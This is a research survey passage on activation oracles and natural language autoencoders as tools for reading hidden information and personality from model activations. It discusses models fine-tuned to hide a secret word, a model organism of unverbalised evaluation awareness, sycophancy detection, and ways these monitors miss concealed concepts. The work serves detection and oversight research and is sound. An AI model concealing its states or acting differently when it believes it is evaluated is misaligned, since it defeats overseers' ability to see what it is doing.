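*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence score to an oracle's answer. It used four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. The target models were copies fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the oracle had to name the word. Combining 20 words, 100 prompts and three questions gave 6,000 cases per oracle for each method.

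The oracles' single free-form answers were correct in 22% to 43% of cases. Their ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, were not useful. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote 100 almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6 27B gave higher ratings, on average, to its wrong answers than to its correct ones.

Forced choice worked best. The researchers calculated the probability that the oracle assigned to each of the 20 words, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and took the most probable word as the answer. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had been taking probability away from the right answer. With forced choice, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% to 96% of the time.

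The same could happen with questions about character. Suppose an oracle gives "assistant" a probability of 0.06, "confidant" 0.03 and "sage" 0.01, with the remaining 0.90 spread over vaguer answers such as "a person". A free answer would probably be vague, but a forced choice among the three characters gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The method suits personality fairly well because an evaluator can list characters or levels of a trait in advance. But forced choice always picks something from the list, even if the assistant has become a character that isn't on it.

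Without a list, the evaluator can sample several answers and use their agreement as the confidence score. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer on the secret-word task only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left an answer in only 19% of cases. At that rate, an evaluator would get no usable answer for about four in five conversations.

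Choosing the settings, such as which layer to use, also requires known answers to check against. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers for Qwen3.6 27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. Researchers know the right answer when the target is a secret word, but to test personality descriptions, an evaluator would first need many dialogues in which readers had rated the replies. A confidence score that is accurate for secret words also might not be accurate for traits, which come in degrees.

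### Concepts an oracle fails to report

Training an oracle on the model it will read can make it worse at detecting what that model hides. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. The results were clearest for copies fine-tuned only on data that taught them to give hints. On these copies, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word in 94% of tests, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same word.

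A linear probe could still find the word in the activations of an oracle that failed to report it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and so never helped distinguish one correct answer from another. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

Developers would naturally train an oracle on their own assistant, which is warm and polite in nearly every conversation. If traits behave like secret words, the oracle might fail to report warmth and politeness while still reporting an unusual trait such as hostility, though nobody has tested this.

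A secret word also stays the same in every conversation, whereas a personality state changes. In November 2026, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tested oracles on something that does change, a model's belief about whether it is being evaluated (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*). Asking the model would have changed its input, so they trained a Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised a test. They then gave an oracle activations from before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in ordinary use.

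The oracle's answers contained a weak signal, but it varied between sets of prompts and was too unreliable to use. The same model did nearly as well with the oracle's fine-tuning switched off, at its own best setting. Linear probes were also unreliable, so the oracle may not be the only problem. The section sign mostly followed cues that a prompt was a test question, and it may have been an imperfect label for what the model believed.

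### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder needs no question at all. It consists of two models: a verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains, training maximises the similarity between the original and the reconstruction:

cos(R(V(h)), h)

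V turns an activation h into a description V(h), and R turns that description back into an activation. This method removes the risk of a leading question, and training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers.

The similarity score applies to the whole description, however, so it is weak evidence for any single claim in it. A description such as "a therapist comforting someone after a divorce" might score well because the divorce is right, even if the therapist is invented. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported claims increase as training for reconstruction goes on. They limited this increase by training the verbaliser with a model of the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of reconstructing a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) adapted the method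 to long transcripts in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* and reduced the number of false claims. Their tests covered hidden knowledge, misleading hints and fabrications, but not personality.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, stay closer to the activation by scoring candidate phrases against it. In their example, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when one speaker used a phrase sarcastically than when another speaker used it sincerely. But the surrounding conversations also differed, so the difference in ranking may reflect that text rather than an attitude.

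### A disposition or a guess from the text

Every method in this section might be inferring personality from text it reconstructs from the activations, a problem researchers call text inversion. More than half of an oracle's training examples reward it for reconstructing nearby text. Given activations from reply 30, it might recover a few consoling phrases and conclude that the assistant is warm, which anyone could do by reading the transcript.

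Li and colleagues tested earlier methods of this kind on six sets of factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, given the original text and no activations, answered 64% correctly, the same as the best method that read activations. They also found that a reader model can answer from what it learned in its own training. When they trained the reader, but not the target model, on facts about invented people, the reader still produced those facts in 12% to 50% of cases. An oracle could similarly describe how assistants usually behave in conversations about divorce, regardless of how the assistant being measured behaved.

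Jakkli and colleagues tested the released Qwen oracles on identical words in different contexts. A model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and the researchers took activations from neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. It was also barely better than chance at detecting when a user's stated preference had swayed the model's reasoning.

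Some of these failures may come from how researchers read the answers. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time. But when they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the oracle ranked a sycophantic case above an honest one 83% of the time. Text inversion could still account for part of this improvement.

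A better control keeps the text the same and changes only the disposition. The evaluator would run one saved transcript through the ordinary assistant and a version fine-tuned to be less agreeable, after checking that the two reply differently to the next message. The oracle would receive activations from the same tokens in both. An oracle that reads the disposition should describe the fine-tuned version as less agreeable, while one that only reconstructs the text would give the same answers for both. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result of this kind for secret words. A verbaliser gave different answers for three fine-tuned models that had processed identical text, which text reconstruction cannot explain.

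The evaluator should also run the oracle with no activations, to see what it answers without them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop paper on the experiments by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends making this check standard. In their tests on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle often did as well or better without activations.

Even the two-version control is incomplete for drift within a single model. Such drift comes entirely from the transcript, so someone who knew the model well enough could predict it by reading. The practical test is to compare the oracle's forecasts of the next replies with those of a similar model that has only the transcript. If the oracle's are no better, an ordinary observer rating is simpler and just as good.

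No study has validated an activation oracle on personality in a long dialogue. Most training examples contained 50 activations or fewer, while a thirty-turn transcript can run to thousands of tokens. The meaning of those activations may also shift as the conversation grows. For now, an oracle is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for scoring it. If it describes the assistant in the marriage conversation as a mystic, the evaluator can reread the replies with that in mind or build a persona vector for mysticism.
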